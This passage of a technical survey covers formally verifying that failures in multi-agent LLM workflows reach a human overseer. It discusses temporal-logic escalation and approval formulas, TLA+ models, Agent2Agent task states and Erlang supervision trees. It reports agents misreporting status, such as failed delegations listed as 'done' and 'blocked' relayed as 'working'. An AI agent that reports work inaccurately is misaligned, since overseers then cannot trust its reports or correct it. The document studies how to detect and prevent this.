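This works when H decides once. Approvals and test results can also change over time, and Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, extends ZipperGen with conditions about the past for such cases. The operator S stands for "since". The formula φ S ψ holds if ψ held at some point and φ has held ever since. The operator @A evaluates a formula at the latest event of agent A that is causally before the current one, which is the latest news of A that could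 have reached the agent making the decision. Combining the two gives

$$P_A(\varphi) := @A\,(\text{true}\; S\; \varphi)$$

which means that φ held at some event of A in the visible past. W1 could use P_H(status = approved) as its condition for paying. But this would remain true after H withdrew the approval, and it could refer to a different invoice. A better condition is

$$@H.\text{invoice} = \text{invoice} \;\wedge\; @H\big((\text{status} \neq \text{withdrawn} \wedge \text{status} \neq \text{pending})\; S\; \text{status} = \text{approved}\big)$$

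The first part compares the invoice H last considered with the one W1 is about to pay. The second part requires an approval that H has not since withdrawn. Excluding "pending" prevents an old approval from counting once H has started on a new invoice.

Bollig's own example has the same structure. One agent tests a software patch, another checks its security, and a third, the Committer, merges it only if both have cleared the current version. The tester can report a pass and later find a failure:

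| Tester's event | Status | Message to the Committer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts on the version | pending | |
| 2. Required tests pass | passed | |
| 3. Sends a report | passed | arrives before the decision |
| 4. A later test fails | failed | |
| 5. Sends an update | failed | still on its way at the decision |

Each agent keeps a vector clock, which lists how many of each agent's events are in its causal past. It attaches this clock to every message, along with the values needed to evaluate the conditions. The Committer's count for the tester is 3, so it evaluates the condition at the tester's event 3, finds a valid pass and merges.

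Bollig intends this result, because an agent can act only on what it has been able to learn. But the gap matters for an irreversible step such as a payment, which could go out while H's withdrawal is still on its way. No condition that uses only received messages can prevent this. Letting H make the last choice does prevent it, provided that H's decision cannot be reversed.

Bollig proved in Lean that the value an agent computes for such a condition always agrees with the formula's definition. The overhead is low. In the code-review example, each event takes 0.05 to 0.07 milliseconds to process, excluding encoding and transmission, and each message carries 1.2 kilobytes of extra data. This data grows with the number of agents, from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32 in a test with 16 simple conditions.

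Current models can write conditions of this kind, at least in simple cases. Bollig asked GPT-6 Astra three times for a workflow in which a pass stays valid until a failure cancels it. All three final versions gave the right answer for each of the 27 possible sequences of three updates. In one run, the model first placed S outside the @ operator, which applied S to the wrong agent's history, but the model's own tests exposed the error. The task did not require the model to match a result to the right version.

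### Calls that never return

On the ZipperGen website, the developers limit their claim to "the coordination layer", and the review example shows why. If W2's call to its language model hangs, O waits for the critique and W1 waits for O's decision, so all three agents are stuck. The theorem still holds because the run could be completed if the call returned. The same happens if a human never answers an approval request.

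Actions can also hide deadlocks, such as the one in which W1 and W2 lock the accounts database and the report template in opposite orders. If each worker takes its locks inside a single action, the workflow contains no messages about the locks, and the theory assumes that both actions will return. The developer has to deal with the locks separately.

The theory does not yet cover time-outs, but a developer can put one inside the action. For example, `review(plan)` can return "no answer" after 30 seconds, and the workflow can include a branch for that value. The action then always returns, as the theorem requires. This helps when a call hangs, but not when W2's whole program has crashed and can't send anything.

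The fixed order of receives can make a stalled worker more harmful. If L's program reads W1's report before W2's, and W2 immediately reports that it is blocked, L won't read that report until W1 has answered. If W1 never answers, L never reads W2's report and can't pass the problem on. Bollig, Függer and Nowak plan to relax the order of receives in later work. The ZipperGen website already shows workflows with parallel branches, but these are not among the six constructs that the theorem covers.

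Prokić and colleagues let a participant wait for several senders at once. They apply this to federated learning, where a server sends a model to several clients, each client trains it on its own data, and the updates return in any order. Writing out every order as a separate branch would take 2 branches for two clients and 120 for five, so they introduce a shorthand. They work bottom-up, without a global description, so sends and receives no longer match automatically. In one of their examples, a participant may take its first message from either of two senders, and if it starts with one of them, it finishes without reading the other's message.

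Other researchers have added crashes to session types. In *Generalised Multiparty Session Types with Crash-Stop Failures (Technical Report)* (2022), a participant that expects a message can have a separate branch for the case in which the sender has crashed. For L, which is waiting for W1, such a type would be

$$\text{W1}\,\&\,\{\,\text{done}.T,\;\; \text{crash}.T'\,\}$$

L continues with T if W1 reports done, and with T′ if L detects that W1 has crashed. T′ might assign the task to another worker or report the failure to O. In *Crash-Stop Failures in Asynchronous Multiparty Session Types* (2023), "crash" is a pseudo-message that nobody sends but that the receiver can select once the sender has crashed.

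*Designing Asynchronous Multiparty Protocols with Crash-Stop Failures* (2023) adds crash branches to global descriptions. Its projection also takes as input a set of participants that the designer assumes will never crash. If the set includes O but not W1, L needs a crash branch when it waits for W1 but not when it waits for O. The designer therefore has to state which agents the chain relies on. In a ZipperGen workflow, this assumption would matter most for the owners of choices, because every agent that takes part in a choice waits for the owner's control message.

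A crash branch is only as reliable as L's failure detector. If L mistakes a slow W1 for a crashed one, L enters T′ while W1 is still working, and T′ may assign the same task to a second worker. If W1 is waiting on a call that hangs, it has not crashed, so L still needs a time-out.

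## Escalation: getting a problem to someone who can act on it

Time-outs and crash branches let L notice that something has gone wrong, but L has to escalate any problem it can't solve itself. When W1 lacks the database password that only H can issue, for example, the request has to travel through L and O, and H's answer has to travel back down:

| Step | What should happen | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
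| Detect | W1 notices that its login fails | W1 takes the empty reply for zero revenue |
| Judge | W1 recognises that it can't issue a password | W1 keeps trying to log in |
| Report | W1 sends blocked to L, with the reason | W1 sends done |
| Pass on | L informs O, and O informs H | L shortens blocked to working |
| Decide | H issues the password or calls off the job | H never reads the message |
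| Resume | The password reaches W1, which continues | H answers, but W1 stays suspended |

Escalation can fail when a problem should be reported or when the answer comes back. *The Agent Board* (Hunt, Nguyen and Gill, 2026) describes a shared task list through which agents hand each other work and wait for events. Three of 16 real delegations failed, but the board listed all three as "done", so a supervisor who read only the status would have had no reason to escalate. In a separate simulation, the agent responsible for waking the others when an event occurred missed 3.6 percent of the wake-ups. A worker that isn't woken stays suspended even though the answer it needs has arrived.

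The running example can't complete the last step. A blocked worker accepts only cancel(t), so H can't send the password down. The chain needs a third command, such as resume(t, x), where x is the missing item.

### Requirements as formulas

The central requirement is that no failure gets stuck below H:

$$G\,\big(\text{failure} \rightarrow F\,(\text{resolved} \vee \text{H informed})\big)$$

A problem is "resolved" when an agent in the chain has solved it, for example because W1's second login worked. H doesn't need to hear about resolved problems. We call this the reporting formula.

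While a problem is waiting for H, the chain shouldn't do anything it can't undo:

$$G\,\big((\text{open} \wedge \neg\,\text{approved}) \rightarrow \neg\,\text{irreversible step}\big)$$

A modeller should apply this approval formula to each task separately. Otherwise, a missing password for the sales report would stop every payment in the company.

Agents also need a limit on how often they try before they ask for help. If W1 may try twice, the formula is

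$$G\,(\text{attempts} \leq 2)$$

W1 could respect this limit by giving up without reporting the problem, so the limit is useful only together with the reporting formula. Attempts also multiply from level to level. If L hands the task out twice and W1 tries twice each time, the chain makes four attempts before O hears of the problem. Programs that restart crashed software use similar limits and pass the failure to the level above once the software exceeds them.

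The reporting formula ends with "H informed", which doesn't imply that H has decided anything. A message that arrives on Friday evening may sit unread until Monday. We could add

$$G\,(\text{H informed} \rightarrow F\,\text{H decided})$$

but a proof would have to extend the fairness assumption to H, who may never look. What a designer can verify is how the chain behaves while H is silent, which is the purpose of the approval formula.

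"H informed" needs a careful definition. If the modeller counts any report of failure as informing H, the reporting formula holds even for the earlier chain, in which L reported every "blocked" as "failed". H should count as informed only after receiving a message that identifies the problem.

### A lost report in TLA+

The following TLA+ model covers the case where W1 fails twice and L summarises "blocked" as "working". It leaves out W2 and includes only one step for O, passing a blocked report to H.

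```
---- MODULE Escalation ----
EXTENDS Naturals
VARIABLES w1, fails, toO, h
vars == <<w1, fails, toO, h>>

Init == w1 = "busy" /\ fails = 0 /\ toO = "none" /\ h = "unaware"

Succeed == /\ w1 = "busy"
           /\ w1' = "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<fails, toO, h>>

Fail    == /\ w1 = "busy"
           /\ fails' = fails + 1
           /\ w1' = IF fails = 1 THEN "blocked" ELSE "busy"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<toO, h>>

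Report  == /\ w1 \in {"blocked", "done"}
           /\ toO' = IF w1 = "blocked" THEN "working" ELSE "done"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<w1, fails, h>>

Tell    == /\ toO = "blocked" /\ h = "unaware"
           /\ h' = "informed"
           /\ UNCHANGED <<w1, fails, toO>>

Next == Succeed \/ Fail \/ Report \/ Tell
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)

Reporting  == [](fails > 0 => <>(w1 = "done" \/ h /= "unaware"))
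RetryLimit == [](fails <= 2)
====
```

The variable toO holds L's latest report to O. A prime marks a variable's value after the step, so the second line of Succeed means that W1 becomes done. The symbols /\ and \/ mean "and" and "or", /= means "not equal to", and [] and <> stand for G and F. The fairness assumption, WF_vars(Next), requires that if the chain stays able to take a step that changes something, it eventually takes one.

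The model has only eight reachable states. The retry limit holds, but the reporting formula fails, with this counterexample:

| Step | w1 | fails | toO | h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | busy | 0 | none | unaware |
| W1's first attempt fails | busy | 1 | none | unaware |
| W1's second attempt fails | blocked | 2 | none | unaware |
| L reports to O | blocked | 2 | working | unaware |

From then on, L can repeat its report forever, and nothing else can happen. A search for deadlocks finds no fault because L can always take another step.

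The repair is to let L pass on W1's state unchanged:

```
/\ toO' = w1
```

O now receives blocked, and Tell becomes possible. The fairness assumption ensures that Tell happens, so the reporting formula holds. The model assumes that every message arrives, but a probabilistic model could estimate how likely the news is to reach H.

A responsiveness check on the link between L and O would also have found this fault, since "working" doesn't count as an answer. But if the faulty line said "failed" instead, the link would pass that check and only the reporting formula would be violated. A time-out at O, which informs H after a limited number of "working" reports, would partly help. H would learn that the job is stuck but would have to search for the reason.

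To represent H's decision, the modeller can add one more step:

```
Decide == /\ h = "informed"
          /\ h' = "decided"
          /\ UNCHANGED <<w1, fails, toO>>

Spec == Init /\ [][Next \/ Decide]_vars /\ WF_vars(Next)
```

The reporting formula requires only that h is no longer "unaware", so it still holds after H has decided. H can take the Decide action, but the fairness assumption doesn't cover it, so H may put it off forever. TLC will then confirm the reporting formula for the repaired chain and reject the formula stating that H eventually decides.

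### When the check passes for the wrong reason

Suppose the modeller forgets to include the step Fail in Next. Then fails stays at 0 and the condition "fails > 0" is never true. The reporting formula holds vacuously, even for the faulty L, because a formula of the form "if A, then B" is true when A never happens. The risk is greatest in models that describe only how a chain should work. For example, the hardware in the CMS model carries out every command it accepts, so checking that model can't show what happens to the report when a device fails to carry one out.

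A simple precaution is to ask TLC to verify that W1 is never blocked:

```
NeverBlocked == w1 /= "blocked"
```

This check should fail. If it passes, the model contains no blocked worker, and its escalation results are worthless. Checking only that "fails > 0" is sometimes true isn't enough, because if W1 could fail once but not twice, it would always recover and L's faulty report would never appear.

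A formal model can also define escalation incorrectly. Phoenix's *Formal Verification for Agent Orchestration* gives developers a TLA+ model of a supervisor that delegates tasks, allows retries and escalates when an agent has used them up. The model contains no human and treats the supervisor's "escalating" state as a successful end, so it can't show whether anyone receives the problem. It also lacks a fairness assumption, so TLC, the TLA+ model checker, would reject its "eventually" formulas by producing a counterexample in which nothing ever happens.

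Adding fairness would expose another fault. The model has a budget for the total number of delegations and a retry limit for each agent. Suppose there is only one agent, with one retry and a budget of one delegation, and the agent fails. The supervisor can't retry because that would exceed the budget, and it can't escalate until the agent has used its retry. The supervisor should also be able to escalate when the budget runs out.

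### The properties of Allegrini and colleagues

Allegrini and colleagues have published the most detailed list of such requirements for language-model agents, with 30 properties. Their host agent has four parts. The core uses a language model to work out what the user wants, and asks the user to clarify unclear requests. A registry lists the available agents and tools. An orchestrator splits the job into sub-tasks and combines the results, and a communication layer sends out the sub-tasks and returns results or errors.

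A sub-task has eleven possible states. If all goes well, it moves from "created" to "ready", "dispatching", "in progress" and "completed", stopping in "awaiting dependency" if it needs results from other sub-tasks. If it goes wrong, it enters "failed", and from there it can move to "retry scheduled" or to "fallback selected", where the host agent turns to a substitute. It enters "error" when nothing has worked. A sub-task can also be "canceled".

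These are the properties that bear most directly on escalation, with the paper's labels (HP for the host agent, TL for the sub-task's life cycle):

| Label | Requirement |
|---|---|
| HP5 | Every sub-task that the host agent sends out eventually produces a result |
| HP13, HP14 | Every call to another agent or a tool eventually gets a response |
| TL1 | Every sub-task eventually ends in completed, error or canceled |
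| TL3 | A sub-task in "fallback selected" eventually goes out again, fails or gets canceled |
| TL9 | A sub-task in error stays there |
| TL10 | Only a failed sub-task can enter "retry scheduled" |
| TL12, TL13 | A failed sub-task moves next to "retry scheduled", error or canceled, or to "fallback selected" if there is a fallback |
| TL14 | A scheduled retry goes out again if the retry policy permits it |

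None of these specifies a maximum number of retries. A sub-task that keeps failing and being retried forever satisfies TL10 and TL12 to TL14 but violates TL1, so a model checker would report it. The modeller would then have to add a limit to the retry policy.

The list also has no counterpart to the reporting formula. HP1 requires a response to every user request, but no property requires the response to mention a sub-task that ended in error. A host agent that sent H a sales report without revenue figures and without a warning could satisfy all 30 properties.

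Two of the other properties, HP10 and HP11, can conflict with HP1 after a permanent failure. Suppose the host agent has three sub-tasks: t1 fetches the revenue figures, t2 fetches the costs, and t3 writes the report from both. W1 can't log in, so t1 ends in error. Under HP10, a sub-task may start only after everything it depends on has succeeded, so t3 never starts. Under HP11, the host agent may respond to the user only after every sub-task has started, but HP1 requires a response. Unless the host agent replaces its plan with one that leaves out t3, it can't meet all three requirements, and HP11 prevents it from telling H about the failure. Changing HP11 to allow a response once every sub-task has either started or been canceled would solve this.

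A model checker would find such a conflict once the model included a permanent failure. But Allegrini and colleagues report neither model checking nor tests on a running system. In their case study, they assign properties to four points of control, including the registry and the orchestrator, and explain which attacks each property should prevent. They leave automatically deriving models from code and checking them for violations to future work.

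### Task states in the Agent2Agent protocol

None of the eleven states represents a sub-task that is waiting for a person. TL12 and TL13 make it hard to represent such a wait, because they require a failed sub-task to leave the failed state in its next step. A modeller could keep the sub-task in "retry scheduled" under a policy that permits no retry until H has answered, but TL1 would then hold only if H always answers.

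The Agent2Agent protocol does have such states. The A2A Project's *Life of a Task* lists "input required" and "auth required" as states that interrupt a task without ending it. W1's missing password belongs under "auth required", which covers missing credentials.

| Situation | Running example | Allegrini and colleagues | Agent2Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work is under way | working | in progress | working |
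| The task has succeeded | done | completed | completed |
| An attempt has failed | failed | failed | failed |
| The agent will try again | – | retry scheduled, fallback selected | – |
| The agent needs help | blocked | – | input required, auth required |
| The agent refuses | – | – | rejected |

The word "failed" has different meanings in the last two columns. For Allegrini and colleagues, a failed sub-task can still recover, and only error is final. In Agent2Agent, failed is final, so a retry has to be a new task. According to Google Cloud, an agent can also reject a task, either at the start or after starting work. A rejection at the start would violate TL4, under which every sub-task in dispatching eventually reaches "in progress". Anyone checking the sub-task properties on an Agent2Agent system therefore has to change some of them first.

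Having the right states doesn't guarantee that agents use them. In an early version of the specification, the A2A Project wrote that an agent in need of further credentials "SHOULD" move the task to "auth required" and give details. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so an agent that reports "failed" instead may be unhelpful but doesn't break a strict rule.

The state an agent reports affects what happens next. Corti, a company that sells AI services for healthcare, documents an Agent2Agent service in which "auth required" pauses the task until someone provides the missing login. If the agent reported "failed" instead, its supervisor couldn't tell a request for a password from a breakdown. The supervisor might also stop listening, since "failed" is a terminal state. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* specifies that a client gets an error if it tries to subscribe to updates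 on a task in a terminal state.

In a chain, each link also has its own task. When W1 moves its task to "auth required", only L learns of it, and L has to interrupt its own task before O can learn of it. For each link, the modeller can require

$$G\,\big(\text{W1 interrupted} \rightarrow F\,(\text{W1 resumed} \vee \text{L interrupted})\big)$$

The protocol defines the vocabulary for these reports, but the agents' own programs determine whether reports are passed on. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes the same distinction more generally, arguing that Agent2Agent makes agents interoperable without making delegation trustworthy, and that a specification is not evidence that implementations follow it.

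### Waiting for an answer

Once H has the message, the chain can wait or carry on. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a control layer that can interrupt an agent at seven points, from when a plan is formed to when the finished action is recorded. One of its six kinds of interruption, Escalate, sends the decision to a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow, and suspends the original agent until the recipient responds. In Tallam's example, a human approver receives a summary of a plan that exceeds a risk threshold.

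If W1 is about to pay an invoice, Escalate enforces the approval formula, because a suspended agent can't take an irreversible step. However, Tallam's definition includes no deadline, so if the approver never responds, the agent stays suspended forever. The recipient can also respond with another Escalate, so two authorities could keep passing a decision back and forth.

Two other interruptions in the design, Pause and Defer, do have time limits. Pause suspends the agent until a condition holds or an optional time-out expires, after which the agent continues. If a developer used Pause to wait for H's approval, the payment would go ahead after the time-out even if H hadn't answered, unless a later check stopped it. Defer also waits for a condition, but if its deadline passes, the control layer evaluates the case again and can choose another interruption. This makes Defer the better model for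 approvals. For example, if H hasn't answered after four hours, the question could go to H's deputy, and if the deputy doesn't answer either, O could cancel the task.

Tallam argues informally for the design's main guarantees but doesn't prove them. Tests of a partial implementation covered how authority shrinks along a chain of delegations and whether the records are complete, but they don't show that an escalation ever gets an answer.

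Long waits need not use much computing time. On Hunt and colleagues' board, a waiting agent writes a note about how to continue, ends its turn and uses no computing time until an event wakes it. In a simulation, the computation used by waiting this way stayed the same however long the wait, while the computation used by repeated checking grew about 165-fold over the range of waits tested. The main drawback of suspension is therefore the delay, which a designer can limit by suspending only the agent that needs help. If W1 waits for its password, W2 can still fetch the costs, but if L is suspended too, nobody reads W2's report.

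### Carrying on with standing decisions

Some designs let the chain continue while H is away. In *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026), the system stores each of the human's answers as a "standing decision". The supervising agent runs in short sessions and reads all standing decisions at the start of each, so it can apply an earlier answer without asking again.

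The system also has a retry rule. Work that fails review goes back to the worker with feedback. If it fails again, it goes up one tier to a more capable model and eventually to the human, although some listed decisions always belong to the human. Each level normally sends a short summary to the level above, but escalation requests pass through uncompressed because a summary could hide them. Sending these requests uncompressed would have prevented L from turning "blocked" into "working".

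Nijkamp and colleagues tested the system on one job, reproducing a published machine learning result. The job ran for ten days, and a human checked in once a day. The supervising agent ran 211 sessions, and the project's records list 25 escalations and nine decisions reserved for the human. The agent reproduced the result, so a chain can make progress for days with about two or three escalations a day. But this was a single run without a comparison, and these counts don't show how many problems should have reached the human but didn't.

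In the approval formula, a standing decision counts as an approval that H gave in advance. It can be out of date, or L can apply it to a case that H never had in mind. Suppose H once told L to use last month's exchange rate if the current one was unavailable. That was fine for an internal draft, but it may be wrong for a tax return. A standing decision therefore needs a scope and an expiry date, and H must be able to withdraw it. If the scope and expiry date are exact fields, a model checker can verify that L never acts outside them. If the decision is a sentence that a language model interprets, the checker must allow for misinterpretation.

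When no standing decision applies, the designer has to compare the cost of waiting with the risk of acting. Let c be the cost of an hour's delay, T the expected wait in hours, p the chance that H would have decided differently, and D the damage in that case. Acting without an answer is cheaper on average if

$$p \cdot D < c \cdot T$$

Suppose H is away for 16 hours and each hour of delay costs $10, so waiting costs $160. L's next step is to use the old exchange rate in a draft. If there is a 5 percent chance that H would object, and redoing the draft would cost $200, acting costs $10 on average, so L should continue. If L's next step is instead to pay a $50,000 invoice to an account it can't confirm, the same 5 percent chance gives an expected loss of $2,500, so L should wait.

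The calculation depends on p, which nobody knows exactly and which a language model may underestimate when it has misunderstood the task. If a step is irreversible, D can be very large, so a small error in p can change the answer. A fixed rule that irreversible steps wait for approval is therefore safer than estimating p each time, and easier to verify. If L can undo a step, the agents can usually continue and report their assumptions later.

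### Too many escalations

A chain that sends every minor problem to H at once can satisfy the reporting formula, the approval formula and the retry limit, but it is still faulty. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) warns that constant requests for approval can lead to habit, fatigue and superficial consent. H may then approve an important request without reading it. The paper recommends asking before steps that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the one who delegated it.

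A modeller can express needless escalation as a safety property:

$$G\,\big(\text{L escalates } p \rightarrow \neg\,\text{L may resolve } p\big)$$

This requires a list of the problems that each level may resolve by itself. For example, L may be allowed to replace a slow worker but not to issue passwords. With such a list, a model checker can detect when L asks too often and when it exceeds its authority.

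A chain can send H more questions than H can answer, even if every question is necessary. Suppose it sends 30 questions a day and H answers 20, in the order they arrive. The backlog grows by 10 a day, so after 30 days, 300 questions are waiting and a new one will get its answer about 15 days later. H eventually answers every question, so the liveness formula "H informed → F H decided" holds, even though the answers come far too late to be useful. If H answers urgent questions first, some of the others may never get an answer.

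The modeller can limit the number of open questions, but this can conflict with the reporting formula. If H may have at most five open questions and a sixth problem arises, L has to hold it back. L can often avoid this by merging related questions. For example, if ten workers lack the same password, L needs to ask H only once, as long as it passes the answer to all ten.

### Incomplete rules in public descriptions

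All these checks require written escalation rules. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They argue that a handover to a person is meaningful only if four things are known: what triggers it, who receives it, what evidence the recipient sees, and what stops in the meantime.

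| Description of escalation | Documents |
|---|---|
| Clear | 7 |
| Partial | 43 |
| Unclear | 10 |
| Visibly absent | 3 |

Documents in the large "partial" group often mentioned human review without specifying when it would happen. Another weak point was the evidence given to reviewers, because a person who sees only the agent's own summary may miss what the agent missed.

The numbers don't measure how common good escalation rules are in practice, because Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with unusually detailed descriptions, one person did most of the coding, and the systems may have rules that their public descriptions omit. But a modeller needs the same four items. The trigger defines "failure" in the reporting formula, the recipient and the evidence define "H informed", and what stops in the meantime determines whether the approval formula holds. For 56 of the 63 documents, a modeller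 would have to guess at least part of this before checking anything.

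## Failed supervisors, restarts and orphaned workers

W1's report that it is blocked can reach H only if L and O are still running. If L crashes, the report does not reach H, and W1 becomes an orphaned worker, one that keeps running after its supervisor has stopped. The best-known method for handling such failures comes from Erlang, a programming language that the telecommunications company Ericsson designed for fault-tolerant systems. Its standard library, OTP, organises a program's processes into a supervision tree, in which supervisors start, stop and restart the processes below them.

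OTP's supervisors only supervise. *Start-phase control of distributed systems written in Erlang/OTP* (Burcsi, Kovács and Tátrai, 2010) explains that the workers at the bottom of the tree do the program's actual work. L, by contrast, supervises W1 and W2 and also combines their results. A developer who followed OTP would split L into a small supervisor written in ordinary code and a language-model agent that runs under it. For simplicity, we keep L as one agent here.

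### Links and exit signals

When an Erlang process ends, every process linked to it receives an exit signal with the reason. According to Erlang/OTP's *Erlang Reference Manual*, links work in both directions, so L and W1 each receive a signal if the other crashes. By default, a process that receives an exit signal also ends, unless the reason is "normal". A process can instead trap exits, which turns the signal into an ordinary message that it can act on.

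In Erlang, supervisors trap exits, but workers usually don't. So if supervisor L crashes, its workers W1 and W2 terminate too, while L's own supervisor, O, receives a message and can restart L. A worker becomes an orphan only in special cases, such as when it traps exits and ignores the message that L has crashed.

### Restart strategies and restart limits

Suppose L has started three workers in this order: W1 extracts the revenue, W2 extracts the costs, and W3 writes the report from both. If W2 crashes, L's restart strategy determines which workers start again:

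| Strategy | Workers that L restarts |
|---|---|
| one_for_one | W2 |
| one_for_all | W1, W2 and W3 |
| rest_for_one | W2 and W3 |

The last strategy suits this job, because W3 may already have used figures from the crashed W2.

Erlang/OTP's *Supervisor Behaviour* defines a supervisor's restart limit with two numbers, MaxR and MaxT. If more than MaxR restarts occur within MaxT seconds, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself, and its own supervisor must then handle the failure. The default is one restart in 5 seconds.

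Let L allow 3 restarts in 5 seconds and O allow 3 in 60 seconds. L now has only W1 and W2, and W1 crashes one second after every start because its configuration file is damaged:

| Time | Event | O's restarts of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | L starts W1 | 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 s | W1 crashes, and L restarts it each time | 0 |
| 4 s | W1's fourth crash exceeds L's limit; L stops W2 and itself, and O restarts L | 1 |
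| 8 s | The new L exceeds its limit, and O restarts it | 2 |
| 12 s | The same happens again | 3 |
| 16 s | L exceeds its limit a fourth time, which exceeds O's limit; O stops itself | 3 |

By then W1 has started 16 times, because restart limits multiply across levels, as retries do. Erlang/OTP's documentation therefore advises against using the same limits at every level.

Equal numbers can also stop the failure from reaching the top at all. If O's limit were 3 restarts in 5 seconds, like L's, O would never reach it, because L gives up only once every 4 seconds. O would restart L forever. In general, if W1 crashes *d* seconds after each start and restarts take no time, L and O both give up only if

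$$R_L \cdot d < T_L \quad\text{and}\quad R_O \cdot (R_L + 1) \cdot d < T_O$$

where R and T are the two numbers in each limit. With three restarts on both levels and *d* = 1, O's period must be longer than 3 × 4 × 1 = 12 seconds.

The first condition is a problem for language-model agents, which may work for ten minutes before they fail. A worker that crashes every ten minutes never exceeds a limit of 3 restarts in 5 seconds. Such agents need a limit on the total number of attempts at a task, like the retry limit in the escalation formulas.

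A supervisor's exit reason can also hide a failure. OTP restarts a "permanent" child whenever it exits, but a "transient" child only after an abnormal exit. A supervisor that exceeds its restart limit exits with the reason "shutdown", which OTP does not count as abnormal. If L is transient, O will therefore treat L's exit as a planned stop and neither restart L nor terminate itself. A developer could easily make L transient by mistake, since the documentation's example of a nested supervisor is transient.

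When O stops, the whole application ends, and no agent is left to tell H. The reporting formula requires that no failure gets stuck below H, so it can hold in this case only if a program outside the tree watches O and alerts H.

### What formal checks of Erlang cover

D'Osualdo, Kochems and Ong (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Erlang-Style Concurrency*, built Soter, a model checker for a core part of Erlang. Erlang programs can create any number of processes, and their message queues can grow without limit, so a search through individual states might never end. Soter instead groups processes into classes and counts how many processes of each class are in each state and how many copies of each message are waiting.

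Suppose any number of workers may ask for a lock on the accounts database. Soter can check whether the count of workers in the state "writing" can ever reach two. The lock is one process, so when it accepts a request, the count for "free" drops from one to zero, and the lock can't accept another request until the first worker releases it. The count for "writing" therefore never exceeds one, however many workers there are.

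This kind of question, whether the counts can reach or exceed given values, is called coverability. It can express safety properties such as mutual exclusion or a maximum queue length. Coverability is decidable for these models, but in the worst case the memory required grows exponentially with the size of the model. D'Osualdo and colleagues tried Soter on 13 programs of 49 to 555 lines (after compilation to Core Erlang, a simpler form of the language), and no run took more than 6.5 seconds. Soter proved the required properties of ten programs, three of them only with a more detailed model, and found a real error in one.

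The other two results were inconclusive because the model allows some behaviour that the program doesn't have. For example, the model counts messages but doesn't keep their order. Soter was also tested on a function that gives each task in a list to its own worker, and it couldn't prove that the function returns only after every worker has answered. This property is nearly the same as the first safety property we required of L.

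Soter's version of Erlang leaves out links and the restart mechanism that depends on them. According to D'Osualdo and colleagues, adding links would require "a major extension" of the semantics. Soter also checks only safety properties, so it couldn't show that an orphaned worker eventually stops. D'Osualdo and colleagues mention another model checker, McErlang, that supports Erlang's fault-tolerant features, but its search may never end if the model has infinitely many states.

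Burcsi and colleagues studied the order in which a supervision tree starts. An OTP supervisor starts its children one at a time and waits for each to confirm that it is ready. If worker W1 needs W2 before it can confirm, but supervisor L starts W1 first, the start deadlocks, because L waits for W1 while W1 waits for a worker that L hasn't started. They have developers list such dependencies in a graph, and let processes with dependencies start in parallel with the others. They argue that the start can't deadlock if the graph has no cycles and doesn't depend on values known only at run time. The parallel start is essential, because W1 and W2 deadlock when started one at a time even though their graph has no cycle. The evidence is an informal argument and a prototype, and doesn't cover restart limits.

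Developers can also check Erlang programs while they run. *Runtime verification in Erlang by using contracts* (Fredlund, Mariño and colleagues, 2018) describes contracts, which are conditions that developers attach to functions, such as a maximum running time. These contracts don't cover a supervisor's restart logic, because that logic is in OTP itself and the code developers write for a supervisor only lists its children and settings.

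To check the restart mechanism, a modeller would have to add a crash step for every agent, including supervisors, and a restart counter for each supervisor. The counters must fall as old restarts drop out of the time window. If they only rose, the model would always end with O giving up and would not show the endless restarts in the example with equal limits.

### Supervisors that don't answer during a restart

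An OTP supervisor handles one event at a time, so when a child crashes, it completes the restart attempt before it reads its next message. Under one_for_all, if one of ten workers crashes, the supervisor stops the other nine in turn, which by default can take up to 5 seconds each, or 45 seconds in total. It then starts all ten, waiting for each to confirm. If L worked this way, it would not read a cancel(t) from O until the restart attempt ended.

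Uwejan and Dogdu (2026), in *Supervision Without Blocking*, examined what goes wrong when developers remove this waiting. They looked at four supervision frameworks for Rust, one of them their own, that run on cooperative runtimes. On such a runtime, a task keeps running until it voluntarily pauses, whereas Erlang can interrupt a process at almost any moment. They found 24 classes of defects, which they sorted into seven families:

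| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Outdated information about a child | L stops W1 on purpose while a report of W1's crash is still in the queue, and the crash doesn't count towards the restart limit |
| Lost notices | W1's death notice gets dropped because a queue is full |
| Wrong order at the end | W1 appears to have stopped but still holds its name, so its replacement can't start |
| Confused identities | A late death notice from the old W1 makes L treat the new W1 as dead |
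| Overlapping group restarts | A restart fails while L is stopping the group, and the group stays stuck |
| Orphans after a forced stop | Somebody kills L before it can stop its workers |
| Blocked stop signals | A command to kill W1 waits for space in W1's full queue |

Eight of the 24 classes arise because the supervisor doesn't block. A blocking supervisor finishes handling each crash before anything else can happen, so a non-blocking one has to achieve the same consistency in other ways.

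The redesign numbers each start of a worker, so that a notice about start 7 of worker W1 can't affect start 8. A single state machine records whether each child is running, stopping, restarting or down, and rejects any sequence of changes that isn't permitted. The supervisor also collects the results of restarts directly instead of waiting for messages that could get lost, so it can answer commands throughout a group restart.

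The redesigned framework passes 241 tests. For two classes of defects, Uwejan and Dogdu also removed the fix and confirmed that the test then failed. Tests can't cover every order of events, and they were auditing their own framework, so the result is weaker than a proof. Each child's four-state record looks small enough for a model checker, which could search the orders the tests missed.

The new supervisor can't always stop a worker quickly. Once a worker starts processing a message, it doesn't act on a stop signal until it has finished. If the worker doesn't exit within a grace period, the runtime aborts it at its next pause, and if it never pauses, nothing inside the program can stop it. Uwejan and Dogdu state that a worker always finishes processing a message it has started, but because of the forced abort, this can be true only if the worker finishes within the grace period. A language-model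 agent that waits ten minutes for its model could exceed that period.

### Orphaned workers

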